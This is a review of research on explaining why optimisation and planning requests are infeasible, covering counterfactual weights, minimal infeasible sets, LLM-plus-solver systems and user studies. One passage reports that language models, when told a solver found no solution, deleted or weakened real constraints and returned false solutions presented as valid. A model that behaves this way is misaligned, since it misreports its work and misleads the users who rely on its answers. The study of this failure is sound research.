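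When the hall is open for five hours, two of them are free on Monday. Let a be 1 if Course A is on Monday and 0 otherwise, and define c the same way for Course C. The solver maximises 3a + 4c subject to 2a + c ≤ 2. The best plan puts Course C on Monday and scores 4. Forcing in Course A scores 3, a loss of 1, so Course A's weight has to rise by 1, from 3 to 4. Korikov and colleagues prove that, for any yes-or-no request, the new weight is the old one plus the loss from forcing the request in, provided the objective adds up such weights. The explanation therefore takes only one more run of the solver, and a system that already reports the loss for an outcompeted request can also report the required rise in weight.

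Requests about timing take more work. In the paper's medical example, a patient has an appointment in three months and asks for one next month. The objective multiplies each patient's wait by a score for medical urgency, so raising this patient's score changes the value of both plans. However, a higher score never makes the early appointment less attractive, so a binary search can find the lowest score that would secure it. The answer might be that the patient would have got the early appointment with a score of 5 instead of 3.

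None of this helps while the hall opens for only four hours, because no plan can include the request. R is therefore empty, and no weight can make Monday optimal.

*Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* (Korikov and Beck, 2021) extends the method to requests that involve several weights. The solver first finds the best plan that includes the request. A second model then finds the smallest change to the weights, and the solver looks for a plan that beats the requested one under the new weights. If it finds one, the second model must choose weights that rank the requested plan at least as high as the plan that beat it. The loop ends when no better plan exists. Inverse constraint programming uses a constraint solver to choose the weights, build the plans, or both. In the paper's scheduling tests, the best combination used mixed-integer programming for the weights and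 constraint programming for the plans.

They also found that many feasible requests have no explanation of this kind. In each of 180 scheduling problems, a user asked for particular start times for some jobs, and a feasible schedule with those times existed. The counts below come from the version of the method that settled the most cases.

| Jobs in the schedule | Weights found | No weights would work | Out of time |
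|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 21 | 39 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 43 | 2 |

For example, suppose a customer wants a job to start at noon on a machine that is otherwise idle from nine. The objective rewards early finishes, so a nine o'clock start scores better at any positive weight, and raising the weight widens the difference.

### Allowing the rules to change too

An explanation for the four-hour hall has to change a number in a constraint. This is harder because each change alters which plans are feasible. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that just deciding whether a suitable change exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one constraint may change. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

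They tried 960 questions about choosing among 10 to 40 items, where each changeable number could move by up to 5%. Their method found the smallest change for 668 questions and showed that no permitted change would work for 250. It reached the ten-hour limit on each of the other 42.

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) compares the exact method with a faster one that doesn't guarantee the smallest change, using similar problems. On the 125 problems that both methods could answer, the faster method cut the median time from 989 seconds to 21 and raised the median size of the change from 36 to 37. It had a slight advantage because it could use fractional changes. It found no answer to 13 problems that the exact method had answered.

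Both groups check a proposed change by solving the changed problem twice, once freely and once with the request forced in. If the two values are equal, some best plan includes the request. A strong counterfactual needs a third run with the request forbidden, which must give a worse value. Goerigk and colleagues allow a small tolerance when comparing values, and warn that stopping a run before it reaches the best plan can give a wrong verdict.

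### A repair for one conflict can leave another

The same test is useful for simpler suggestions. Moving Course B might resolve one conflict and leave another, as with the ninth hour at the machine shop. For example, Course A's students might have a laboratory class at the hour the lecturer wants.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm avoids this failure because each of its checks includes every constraint it has kept. But turning its result into an instruction can introduce a different error. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" can create a new conflict, for example if Course B's lecturer is away on Tuesdays, whereas weakening it to "Monday or Tuesday" cannot, because every timetable allowed before is still allowed. The administrator should therefore enter the change in the full model exactly as staff would carry it out, and solve again. Khan likewise warns that the calculation of the cheapest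 change to a satellite mission may only approximate the full scheduling problem.

Solving again also reveals side effects. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization* (Korikov, 2022), a factory manager learns that an order for brakes would have been ready within a week if its priority had been at least two levels higher. The manager can then produce the new schedule and judge whether the earlier brakes are worth the delays to other orders.

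### Who can make the change

The administrator can act on the suggestion to move Course B, but the lecturer can't, and whoever teaches Course B may object. So the modeller needs to record which constraints can change and who can change each one.

Korikov and colleagues let only the questioner's own weight change, partly because an explanation based on other people's weights could reveal private information. In Korikov and Beck's delivery example, a customer can act on the answer by paying $50 to raise the priority of one order and $30 to raise that of another. A patient cannot choose their urgency score, but Korikov and colleagues point out that the patient could get a second opinion on it or challenge its use.

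If any number may change, the smallest change can be useless to the person asking. Engelhardt and colleagues give an example with ten items, where the chosen ones must weigh at least 2,358 in total and cost as little as possible. The best plan uses three items that weigh 2,401 together. The smallest change that gets item 0 into the plan leaves item 0 as it was and takes 44 off the combined weight of those three, so the old plan weighs 2,357 and falls one unit short. If each item came from a different supplier, the supplier of item 0 would learn only that its rivals' products would have had to be slightly lighter.

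An answer the questioner cannot act on may still inform somebody else. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) consider a small electricity network whose cheapest generator runs at 234 megawatts out of a possible 500. They explain that for it to run at 400 or more, demand at one point in the network would have to be 190 megawatts instead of 140. The generator's owner cannot control that demand, but for a regulator the answer is evidence that congestion on the power lines was limiting the generator's output, since it was already the cheapest.

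Kurtz and colleagues suggest letting each person state which numbers they can change and by how much. In their example of a food-aid programme, a supplier can lower its prices but can't change the nutritional requirements. The lecturer's list might include a different travel day or a shorter class. Korikov and Beck consider it not particularly helpful to be told that no change on the list would be enough, but knowing this would at least save the lecturer from rearranging a trip for nothing.

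## Impossible trips and business plans: language models that consult a solver

The lecturer's timetable already existed as a constraint model, but a traveller or a factory manager usually has only a description in words. Somebody has to turn that description into constraints before a solver can check it. Several research groups now use language models to do this, and to write the explanation when the solver finds a request impossible.

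### A trip with no flight

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. The user describes a trip, including its length, cities and budget. A language model lists the steps needed to state the trip as constraints, then writes Python code for each step, guided by examples from the researchers. The code looks up flights and hotels and passes the constraints to Z3, Microsoft's solver for formulas that mix logic and arithmetic.

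If the trip is possible, Z3 finds a plan. GPT-4 met every condition on 4.4% of 180 possible trips when it planned alone and on 93.3% when it wrote constraints for Z3. OpenAI's o1-preview, then the company's strongest reasoning model, met every condition on 10% when it planned alone.

If the trip is impossible, Z3 returns an infeasible core. In one example, the core contains "invalid flight for transportation 0", the label of a constraint on the first leg. The language model looks up that leg, finds no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, searches for cities with a flight and suggests one of them. The user can agree, refuse or state a preference. The language model then edits the code and Z3 checks the new trip. This process repeats until Z3 finds a plan or no rounds remain.

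Z3's cores can contain only labelled constraints. The researchers' sample code doesn't label the constraints on travel dates, so the traveller never sees them among the reasons.

Z3 does not minimise its cores unless the programmer turns that option on, and Hao and colleagues do not describe minimising them. A core could therefore list both the budget and the wish for non-stop flights, even if the budget alone rules out the trip. If the language model proposes changing both, the new trip will pass Z3's check, but the traveller will have given up non-stop flights unnecessarily.

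### Repairing 51 impossible trips

To test the repairs, Hao and colleagues wrote UnsatChristmas, a set of 39 impossible requests for international trips in Christmas week 2023. A request could fail because of its budget, or because it asked for non-stop flights, an airline or a kind of attraction that was not available. Twelve requests failed for one reason, 18 for two, eight for three and one for all four, so fixing a single problem would still leave 27 of them impossible. The researchers also altered 12 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States, to make them impossible.

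All the users were simulated. One agreed to every suggestion. Each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination, and gave that as the reason for refusing. There were six users for UnsatChristmas and five for the TravelPlanner requests. A run succeeded if it ended with a feasible trip.

| Version of the system | UnsatChristmas | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
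| Complete, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Users answer only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Without the solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

With ten rounds, the core raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on UnsatChristmas and by five on the TravelPlanner requests, a difference of only three runs out of 60. The benefit depended on what the user would accept. When the UnsatChristmas user insisted on the destination, the core raised the rate from 54% to 85%. When the user insisted on the budget, the rate was 59% with the core and 62% without it. This may be because a core can show that the budget is part of the conflict, but not which other change would save enough money.

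Removing the solver lowered the success rate far more, but that version also had only one attempt, with no check on the result. The solver's repeated checks therefore seem to have mattered more than its reasons. The success rate doesn't measure how much of the original trip survived, so a system that replaced three cities would score as well as one that found a different flight.

### Questions about a planner's own model

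*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) introduced OptiChat, a GPT-4 chatbot for people who use a planning model that an expert has written. When the planning model is infeasible, OptiChat calls the solver Gurobi to extract a minimal infeasible set. GPT-4 then explains the conflict in ordinary language and suggests which numbers could change in practice. For example, a factory can enlarge a storage tank but cannot add hours to a day.

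Once the user has chosen which numbers may change, the solver looks for the smallest total change that makes the model feasible. If the constraints are Ax ≤ b and only the limits in b may change, the task is to

minimise Σ δᵢ subject to Ax ≤ b + δ and δ ≥ 0,

with δᵢ = 0 for every limit that must stay as it is. For the machine job, suppose the shop is willing to open longer and call in the operator. The smallest change is then one more opening hour and three hours of the operator's time. If the shop will only open longer, this task has no solution. The plain sum counts an hour and a euro as equal, but Chen and colleagues note that weights could reflect what each change costs.

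The version in *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) also answers "why not?" questions. The language model writes the user's request as a constraint, and the solver runs again. If the request is feasible but worse than the optimal plan, the user sees what it would cost. In one example, adding a boiler or a furnace raises the lowest possible cost from $673,000 to $1.329 million.

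If the request is infeasible, OptiChat reports that, but the procedure does not extract a minimal infeasible set. In another example, a manager asks why the company should not limit itself to one centre for recovering used products. The solver finds no feasible plan under that limit, and OptiChat replies that two centres are necessary and that a single one "might not have sufficient capacity". The solver proved that two are necessary, but the capacity explanation is the language model's guess, and the manager cannot tell which is which. OptiChat already has a tool for extracting minimal infeasible sets, so running it on the augmented model could replace the guess with the actual conflict.

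Chen and colleagues tested the 2025 version of OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 models. With OpenAI's o3, it was right on 90% of questions about repairing an infeasible model and 78% of "why not?" questions. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 90% and 62%. To answer a repair question, the language model only has to choose a ready-made function and fill in its inputs, but to answer a "why not?" question it has to write a new constraint. When they removed the ready-made functions, accuracy on repairs fell to 33% with o3 and to zero with GPT-4.1. The repair score measures the choice of function and inputs, not the wording of the explanation.

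In the 2023 study, eight inexperienced and seven experienced users tried to repair infeasible models with OptiChat. The inexperienced users reported a success rate of 88%, and the experienced users reported 97%. The experienced users also repaired 38 models by their own methods, such as relaxing constraints or switching them off. The study gives times for those repairs but not for the ones made with OptiChat, so it does not show how much time the chatbot saved.

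By their own estimates, experts took 23 to 55 minutes to describe an infeasible model and diagnose it, even with a tool for extracting minimal infeasible sets, while OptiChat took less than a minute. But the experts took 18 to 40 minutes just to describe a feasible model, which needs no diagnosis. Once they understood the models, the experienced users in the 2023 study diagnosed 33 of the 38 in under 15 minutes each by their own methods. A planner who uses the same model every week already understands it, so OptiChat would save them much less time than the comparison with experts suggests.

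### Several repairs to choose from

The smallest repair can lead to an inefficient plan. Suppose a firm has 21 parcels to deliver and two vans that can carry up to ten each. Letting one van carry 11 is the smallest repair, but the vans might then have to drive 90 kilometres. Letting one carry 13 might cut the distance to 70.

*Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents MOID, a system that offers the planner both options. It treats total distance and the amount by which the routes break the constraints as separate objectives. An evolutionary search repeatedly alters a group of routes and keeps the best, until it has a range of results in which improving one objective means worsening the other. A language model writes a program that turns each result into a suggestion, such as raising one van's limit to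 13.

Li and colleagues tested MOID on 50 kinds of infeasible routing problem with 25 locations each. On the basic problem, which limits only how much each vehicle can carry, MOID scored 1.09 and OptiChat scored 0.11 on a measure of the range and quality of the trade-offs. That measure favours methods that return many repairs over those that return one, and no planners judged the suggestions.

MOID suggests repairs without using a core. Each suggestion comes with routes that anyone can check against the loosened limits, so the planner has good evidence that the repair works. But the search cannot prove that the original problem was impossible, since it may have missed a feasible set of routes.

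### A badly written model or an impossible problem

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that writes the whole optimisation model. The system interviews a manager, asks for data and generates the solver code. If the solver reports infeasibility, the language model revises the code and tries again.

Xie points out that this helps only with what he calls formulation infeasibility, where the model contains a mistake. It cannot help with problem infeasibility, for example when the factories' total capacity is less than customers' total demand. Xie proposes a classifier to tell the two apart and a minimal infeasible set to explain the second kind, but has implemented neither. He writes that no language-model tool for optimisation yet provides such explanations, although OptiChat had provided them since 2023.

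Retrying an impossible problem can waste time, and it can also lead a system to delete a real constraint, because that is the easiest way to make the problem feasible. Yet many systems treat infeasibility as a bug. *SemOPT* (2026), for example, puts it in the same category as code that fails to run. Common benchmarks give developers little reason to handle it differently. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined twelve of them, and "infeasible" was the correct answer to only two of the 3,034 problems.

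Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested whether a minimal infeasible set discourages language models from deleting real constraints. One impossible problem was to colour four regions that all border each other, using only three colours, so that no neighbours match. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that the solver had found no solution, it weakened the colouring rule and returned a map with two matching neighbours. When it was told that the colouring rule was the conflict, it kept the rule and correctly reported that the problem was impossible.

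Across 14 impossible problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 returned false solutions to 11 when given the plain message and to one when given the minimal set. Google's Gemma 4 returned none with either message. Sarkar credits the minimal set for the difference, but the message with the set also told the model to leave its constraints unchanged if the problem was truly infeasible, an option the plain message did not mention. Including that instruction in both messages would have shown how much of the improvement came from the set.

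A minimal infeasible set can also expose a translation error. For a roster of six workers over five days, the set contained the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each worker's shifts. The language model had made the last day's requirement stricter than in the text, and it identified this error and corrected it. Such corrections were not reliable. With Gemma 4, the system solved none of the scheduling problems without repairs and a third with repairs guided by minimal sets.

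Gemma 4 answered 98.7% of the 77 test problems correctly when it reasoned step by step without a solver, and 89.6% when it used the solver and minimal sets. Sarkar concludes that the solver's advantage on problems of this size is proof rather than accuracy.

*OptiRepair* (2026) applies a similar method to supply-chain models. In the first stage, the language model receives minimal infeasible sets and attempts repairs for up to 20 rounds. The second stage checks whether the repaired plan makes practical sense.

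### A valid proof about the wrong request

Suppose a traveller asks for "non-stop flights if possible" and the language model writes a constraint that every flight must be non-stop. No such flight exists to the city she chose, so the solver returns a minimal infeasible set containing her destination and the non-stop rule. The set is sound for the constraints as written, and a second solver or an exact proof checker would confirm it. But she stated only a preference for non-stop flights, and the trip she asked for is possible with a stop.

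An extra or overly strict constraint can make a possible request look impossible. A missing constraint may lead to a plan that breaks a real rule, but it can't make a refusal wrong, because adding constraints never resolves a conflict.

The traveller only has to compare the cited constraints with her request and with the facts to check a refusal, however badly the language model translated the rest, whereas checking a plan would also require making sure that no requirement was missing. This is a practical advantage of a short minimal infeasible set, provided that the set includes everything the proof depends on. If the proof also depends on unlabelled constraints or a flight database, a mistake in either can still produce a false refusal.

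The traveller also has to see the constraint that the solver used. A language model that misread "if possible" as a strict requirement might still describe the rule as "your preference for non-stop flights", and she would recognise her own words and accept the refusal. Fixed templates, like those Lera-Leri and colleagues use for degree rules, avoid this because they produce the sentence from the constraint itself.

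### How often translations go wrong

Recent models still make translation errors. *OR-License* (2026) classifies the errors that eleven models made in complete optimisation projects. Mistakes in fixed constraints made up 42.7% of the errors by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest category was implementation and delivery, at 33.3% of its errors. These shares don't measure how often either model made errors.

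With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ORPilot reached the correct optimal value on 75% of IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems. Xie reports that most failures across three benchmarks were wrong answers that the solver accepted as optimal, so they never triggered a retry. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test of problems with several combined parts in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs produced a feasible solution but only 0.5% formulated the problem correctly.

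Language models also invent constraints outside planning, and such constraints can cause false refusals. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models translated legal texts into code for Z3 and added assumptions that the texts did not contain, such as survival obligations.

The optimisation benchmarks consist almost entirely of feasible problems, so their scores are little help in estimating how often a reported conflict comes from a mistranslated constraint. Measuring that would require a large set of feasible and infeasible requests, and a check of every cited constraint against the wording of the original request.

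### Checking the translation

A language model often writes the mathematics first and then the code, and the two may differ. Zhang and colleagues check this part of the translation exactly. Their tool, ORSMT, uses a solver to search for a plan that either version permits and the other forbids. If the mathematics limits a machine to eight hours a day and the code limits it to nine, a nine-hour day is such a plan. If no such plan exists, the two versions permit exactly the same plans. A further check compares how they rank those plans.

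They applied this to 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5, a 2024 family of models. ORSMT proved that the mathematics and the code matched in 7,867 cases and differed in 1,905. In most of the others, at least one of the two was missing or unusable. Zhang and colleagues then ran two alternative checks on the same pairs.

| Check | Mismatched pairs flagged | Matching pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-Verifier, in which a language model judges the structure | 86.9% | 58.2% |
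| ReLoop, which changes numbers and observes the effect | 9.5% | 0.4% |

A language model acting as judge therefore raised many false alarms, while the behavioural test missed most mismatches. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) warns that language models find errors in code much more easily than errors in the underlying optimisation model.

Even when the mathematics and the code agree, both may misrepresent the request. About 42% of Qwen2.5's matching pairs still gave a wrong answer, most likely because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. ORSMT can also test a model against individual requirements from the original text, but those requirements must first be translated into logic.

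An impossible request makes a model infeasible, and any two infeasible models would count as equal, even with no constraints in common, because neither permits any plan. ORSMT therefore checks feasibility separately and certifies a match only between feasible models. A "why not?" question can still be handled by comparing the two versions before adding the request constraint, while both have solutions.

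Some translation errors are easier for the user to catch. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) has a language model list every number in the description and its role, then checks that each value appears in the text. This check catches an invented budget but misses a real budget that the model applied to the wrong thing.

ORPilot shows the manager a summary before it writes any code. In one test, the summary wrongly listed storage limits, production costs and revenues as varying from month to month and the warehouses as starting with stock, and the user corrected both mistakes. The traveller could catch the mistake in her case the same way if the system showed her the line "every flight must be non-stop" before suggesting another city.

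## Conflicting mission goals and logic puzzles: what people do with a minimal set

A traveller who cannot have a cheap, non-stop trip to the city she chose has to decide which wish to give up. Space mission planners make the same kind of decision with many more wishes. Scientists may want more pictures and soil samples than a rover has the power to collect, and they often don't know how much each one matters until they see what it would displace. Researchers have tested explanations based on minimal infeasible sets on several hundred people.

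### Goals that cannot all be met

In *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed in 2020 to answer "why does the plan not meet this goal?" by naming the goals that would have to be given up to meet it. These answers rely on minimal unsolvable goal subsets, called goal conflicts here for short. A goal conflict is a group of goals that no plan can meet together, but if any one is dropped, some plan meets the rest. It is a minimal infeasible set drawn only from the goals, with the roads, the fuel and the other rules held fixed.

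Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give a delivery example with five packages and two trucks, each with enough fuel for three stretches of road. The user has eleven goals:

1. Package 0 reaches the blue house.
2. Package 1 reaches the green house.
3. Package 2 reaches the blue house.
4. Package 3 reaches the orange house.
5. Package 4 reaches the post office.
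6. Package 4 reaches the packing station.
7. The red truck avoids the road between the café and the packing station.
8. Packages 0 and 2 travel in the same truck.
9. Packages 2 and 3 travel in the same truck.
10. The blue truck visits the café.
11. Package 0 arrives before package 1.

There are ten goal conflicts: {2, 6}, {3, 8}, {5, 6}, {5, 7}, {7, 8}, {2, 4, 9}, {3, 6, 9}, {4, 7, 9}, {6, 8, 10} and {4, 6, 9, 10}. Some are obvious because they require package 4 to end up in two places. Others depend on the fuel and the map, and few people would spot them unaided.

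Suppose the current plan meets only goals 1, 3, 4 and 9. To find out why it does not also meet another goal, the user looks for conflicts that consist of that goal and goals the plan already meets.

| Goal to add | Conflicts that contain it | What has to go |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (package 1) | {2, 6}, {2, 4, 9} | goal 4 or goal 9 |
| 8 (packages 0 and 2 together) | {3, 8}, {7, 8}, {6, 8, 10} | goal 3 |
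| 10 (blue truck at the café) | {6, 8, 10}, {4, 6, 9, 10} | nothing |

A complete list also lets the user check, without running the solver again, whether a proposed exchange, such as package 1 for package 3, would lead to another conflict. Any selection that contains none of the ten conflicts is certain to have a plan. However, somebody has to compute the whole list in advance.

Leaving out a goal makes Eifler and Hoffmann's sample answer about the café unsound, just as GPT-4o's omissions did with its explanations of the degree plans. They answer that if the blue truck visits the café, either package 3 stays undelivered or packages 2 and 3 travel separately. By their own list, however, the three goals involved (4, 9 and 10) are compatible, and the conflict arises only if package 4 also has to reach the packing station. The package 4 goal is probably missing because, when showing a conflict,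 their tool hid any goal that the current plan did not meet.

The workshop paper *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, still describes the answers in a way that allows this error. In the version they published in 2022, a conflict counts as an answer only if the plan meets all its other goals, which is the rule in the table above.

### Three hundred test runs

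*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022) is the largest test of these explanations. Eifler and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected 100 runs for each of three planning problems. In half of the runs, the participant could ask questions about the plan. Many people worked on more than one problem, always with the same version of the tool.

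Participants selected goals, received a plan that met them, and could revise their selection for up to 30 minutes. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. The planning software did not use the points, so participants had to find the best combination themselves. Those who could ask questions learned which goals prevented another from being met, or that the other goal could be met too. The rest had to find this out by trying different selections.

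| Problem | Goals | Goal conflicts | Effect of explanations on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon of errands and lifts | 13 | 25 | significantly higher throughout |
| Parcel deliveries with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | significantly higher from 15 minutes on |
| A Mars rover's tasks | 14 | 102 | slightly higher, not significant |

The explanations helped least in the problem with the most conflicts. Eifler and colleagues attribute this partly to inexperience, because participants who had used the tool before did better with the rover than newcomers did. The explanations gave these returning participants a larger advantage, but it was still not significant.

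Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in all three problems. They also tended to be more satisfied with their scores when they had explanations, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

The benefit is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question. They could not exclude the equivalent people from the other group, so the group with explanations may have contained more committed participants. Second, a higher score does not prove that a participant understood the conflicts, because an answer such as "yes, you can have that goal too" helps even if they ignore the reasons. Such an answer takes only one feasibility check to produce.

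Eifler and colleagues also asked the group without explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers described conflicts between goals, which suggests that people find this kind of explanation natural. Another 14% were questions about the rules, such as whether a guitar could stay at the music school after the lesson. Showing a goal conflict cannot answer these questions, because goal conflicts are derived from the rules.

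### The same conflicts in a chat

In the 2022 tool, people had to pick their questions from a fixed form. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that lets people type questions in their own words. As in TRACE-cs, a language model translates the questions and answers, and a separate program finds the conflicts.

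The program uses different sets for different kinds of question. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, and the last two clash. If the parent asks why they can't cook, the program gives the goal conflict, which is dinner and the match. If they ask how they can find time to cook, it uses a correction set and answers that they could cancel the match.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested the chat on 131 people with a harder version of the afternoon problem, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. One group used the chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The other chose from a menu of questions and read answers built from templates. Both groups received answers based on the same conflicts and correction sets.

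| | Chat (66 people) | Menu and templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The chat did not significantly change scores, but people who used it rated the explanations significantly more helpful. Within the chat group, those who asked more questions tended to score higher. This does not show that asking questions raised their scores, because people who try harder may both ask more questions and score higher.

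Chat users mostly asked whether a goal would fit rather than why it had been left out. The chat encouraged this by often suggesting the question "can I add any other goals while keeping the current ones?", which can replace a dozen separate questions from the menu. The chat had suggested over 60% of the questions that users asked in it. In an earlier pilot, users had struggled to think of questions.

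Fouilhé and colleagues manually checked 100 of the chat's translations of questions and found 91 correct. They did not check whether the English answers were faithful to the conflicts. With 224 conflicts, the language model often has to select or summarise them, and it could easily leave out a goal that a conflict depends on.

### When a minimal set is too hard to follow

In the parent's goal conflict, anyone can see why dinner and the match clash. A larger set can be easier to follow when broken into a sequence of small steps, as with the five whole numbers described earlier. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) describe how to build such a sequence in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*. Each step uses a few constraints and some known facts to derive a new fact, which later steps can use.

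The main example is a puzzle about people in a restaurant, which a reader sent in after getting stuck. The solver has to work out who ate which pasta, with which sauce and at what price. At one point, the solver knows that Damon did not eat the farfalle and that neither the capellini nor the tagliolini costs $16. One clue is that whoever ordered the rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. It follows that the farfalle does not cost $8, but few readers will see why.

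The program therefore explains this inference by contradiction:

1. Suppose the farfalle costs $8. Damon did not eat it, so he did not pay $8.
2. The farfalle has only one price, so it does not cost $16.
3. The capellini and the tagliolini do not cost $16 either, so the rotini does.
4. By the clue, Damon must then have paid $8 or $24. Nothing costs $24, and step 1 ruled out $8, so the assumption was false.

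Each step comes from a minimal infeasible set. To justify step 3, the program assumes the opposite, that the rotini does not cost $16, and adds this to the rules and known facts. The result is infeasible, and a minimal infeasible set consists of the assumption, the three facts about the other pastas, and the rule that some pasta costs $16. The three facts and the rule are the reasons for the step. They explain why the rotini cannot have another price in the same way that a minimal infeasible set explains to a customer why a job was refused.

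At every stage, many facts could come next, and each may have several possible explanations. Bogaerts and colleagues score each candidate step for difficulty, and their program adds the lowest-scoring one it finds. The scores are lower for steps that use the puzzle's standing rules than for steps that use its clues, because people find a rule such as "each pasta has one price" easy to apply. The program breaks a hard step into smaller ones only if every smaller step scores lower than the original. Sometimes no such breakdown exists, and the program leaves the hard step whole.

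### Steps towards a contradiction

The same method can explain why a set of constraints has no solution, if the steps continue until they reach a contradiction. Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences*, give an example with four whole numbers between 0 and 3, called p, q, r and s:

- p + q ≤ 1
- q + 2r ≤ 4
- 3s + p + r ≤ 1
- all four numbers are different

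A program that always takes the next easy inference may go through all four constraints in turn, but two steps are enough to show the contradiction. By the third constraint, p, r and s are each at most 1. The last constraint requires them to be different, but three different whole numbers cannot all be 0 or 1.

Bleukx and colleagues remove a step from an explanation if the remaining steps still reach the contradiction. In tests on Sudoku puzzles with one wrong number filled in, this shortened the average explanation from about 80 steps to 26.

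They also tried extracting a minimal infeasible set first and explaining only that. This made the Sudoku explanations harder, even though there were fewer constraints to consider. After shortening, the explanations had 28 steps instead of 26, and the hardest step combined two constraints on average instead of one. A constraint that the proof doesn't need may still provide an easy way to reach a useful fact. Without it, the reader has to combine other constraints to reach that fact. The constraints that a deletion filter discards can therefore be worth keeping for someone who wants to follow the argument.

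### Building the steps from a solver's proof

Finding these sequences one step at a time is slow, so *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (November 2025) starts from the proof that a certifying solver records as it works.

These proofs are unsuitable for human readers in their original form. They contain variables that the software introduced for its own use, and many of their conclusions have the form "x is not 3 or y is not 2", which is awkward to keep in mind. The method converts the proof in stages:

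1. It deletes each step whose conclusion involves an internal variable, and passes that step's reasons on to the later steps that relied on it.
2. It replaces the solver's versions of the constraints with those the user wrote.
3. It removes steps that nothing later depends on.
4. It deletes conclusions that involve more than one variable, again passing on their reasons, and merges steps that have the same reasons.

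The program can then shorten the reasons for each remaining step by extracting a minimal infeasible set. The table compares the results with those of the earlier method by Bleukx and colleagues. The modelling errors are mistakes added deliberately to working models, and the figures for them cover the 73 models that every method could explain.

| | Earlier method | Converted proof | Converted proof with shortened reasons |
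|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop schedules: steps | 2.1 | 24.3 | 2.2 |
| Constraints in the hardest step | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Sudoku: steps | 37.2 | 85.9 | 62.6 |
| Constraints in the hardest step | 1.2 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Modelling errors: steps | 7.3 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Constraints in the hardest step | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

On the schedules and Sudokus, converting the proof without shortening the reasons was about 100 times faster than the earlier method. Even the slowest variant was at least ten times faster on all three kinds of problem. The earlier method ran out of time or memory on 29 of 102 models with errors.

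The paper describes the best of the new explanations as similar in quality to the old ones. This is fair for the schedules, where both methods need about two steps with one constraint each. For Sudoku, however, the new explanations are two-thirds longer, and their hardest steps combine nearly three times as many constraints on average. A few very hard puzzles account for much of the difference in constraints, since more than half of the puzzles had no step that needed more than one.

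### Whether shorter explanations are clearer

That comparison measures quality by counting steps and constraints, and no one read the explanations. Bogaerts and colleagues also reason that smaller explanations are easier to understand, and leave it to others to find out what makes a step feel difficult. Khan and Lera-Leri and colleagues preferred short sets without testing whether people understood them better.

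*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) gives a Sudoku example in which the shorter explanation is harder to follow. One way to show that a cell contains a 6 uses four filled cells and three rules, and another uses eight filled cells and one rule. The second is longer, but the reader only has to see that the other eight numbers are taken.

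The researchers asked 30 people to compare pairs of Sudoku explanations. After each choice, a program adjusted the weights it gave to features such as the number of filled cells or row rules. It then used Gamba and colleagues' method to find the explanation with the lowest total weight. Participants later went through a new puzzle and, at each step, chose between the smallest explanation and the one the program predicted they would like.

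| Comparisons used for learning | Chose the smallest | Chose the learned one | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 50 | 13% | 73% | 14% |

After 30 comparisons, 71% of people already chose the learned explanation. So the smallest explanation is a reasonable default when little is known about the reader, but most people preferred something else once the program had learned their tastes. The study measured preference rather than understanding, since nobody had to use the explanations to solve a puzzle or spot an error. The program also learned separate weights for each person, so the result does not provide a better general rule than "use the smallest".

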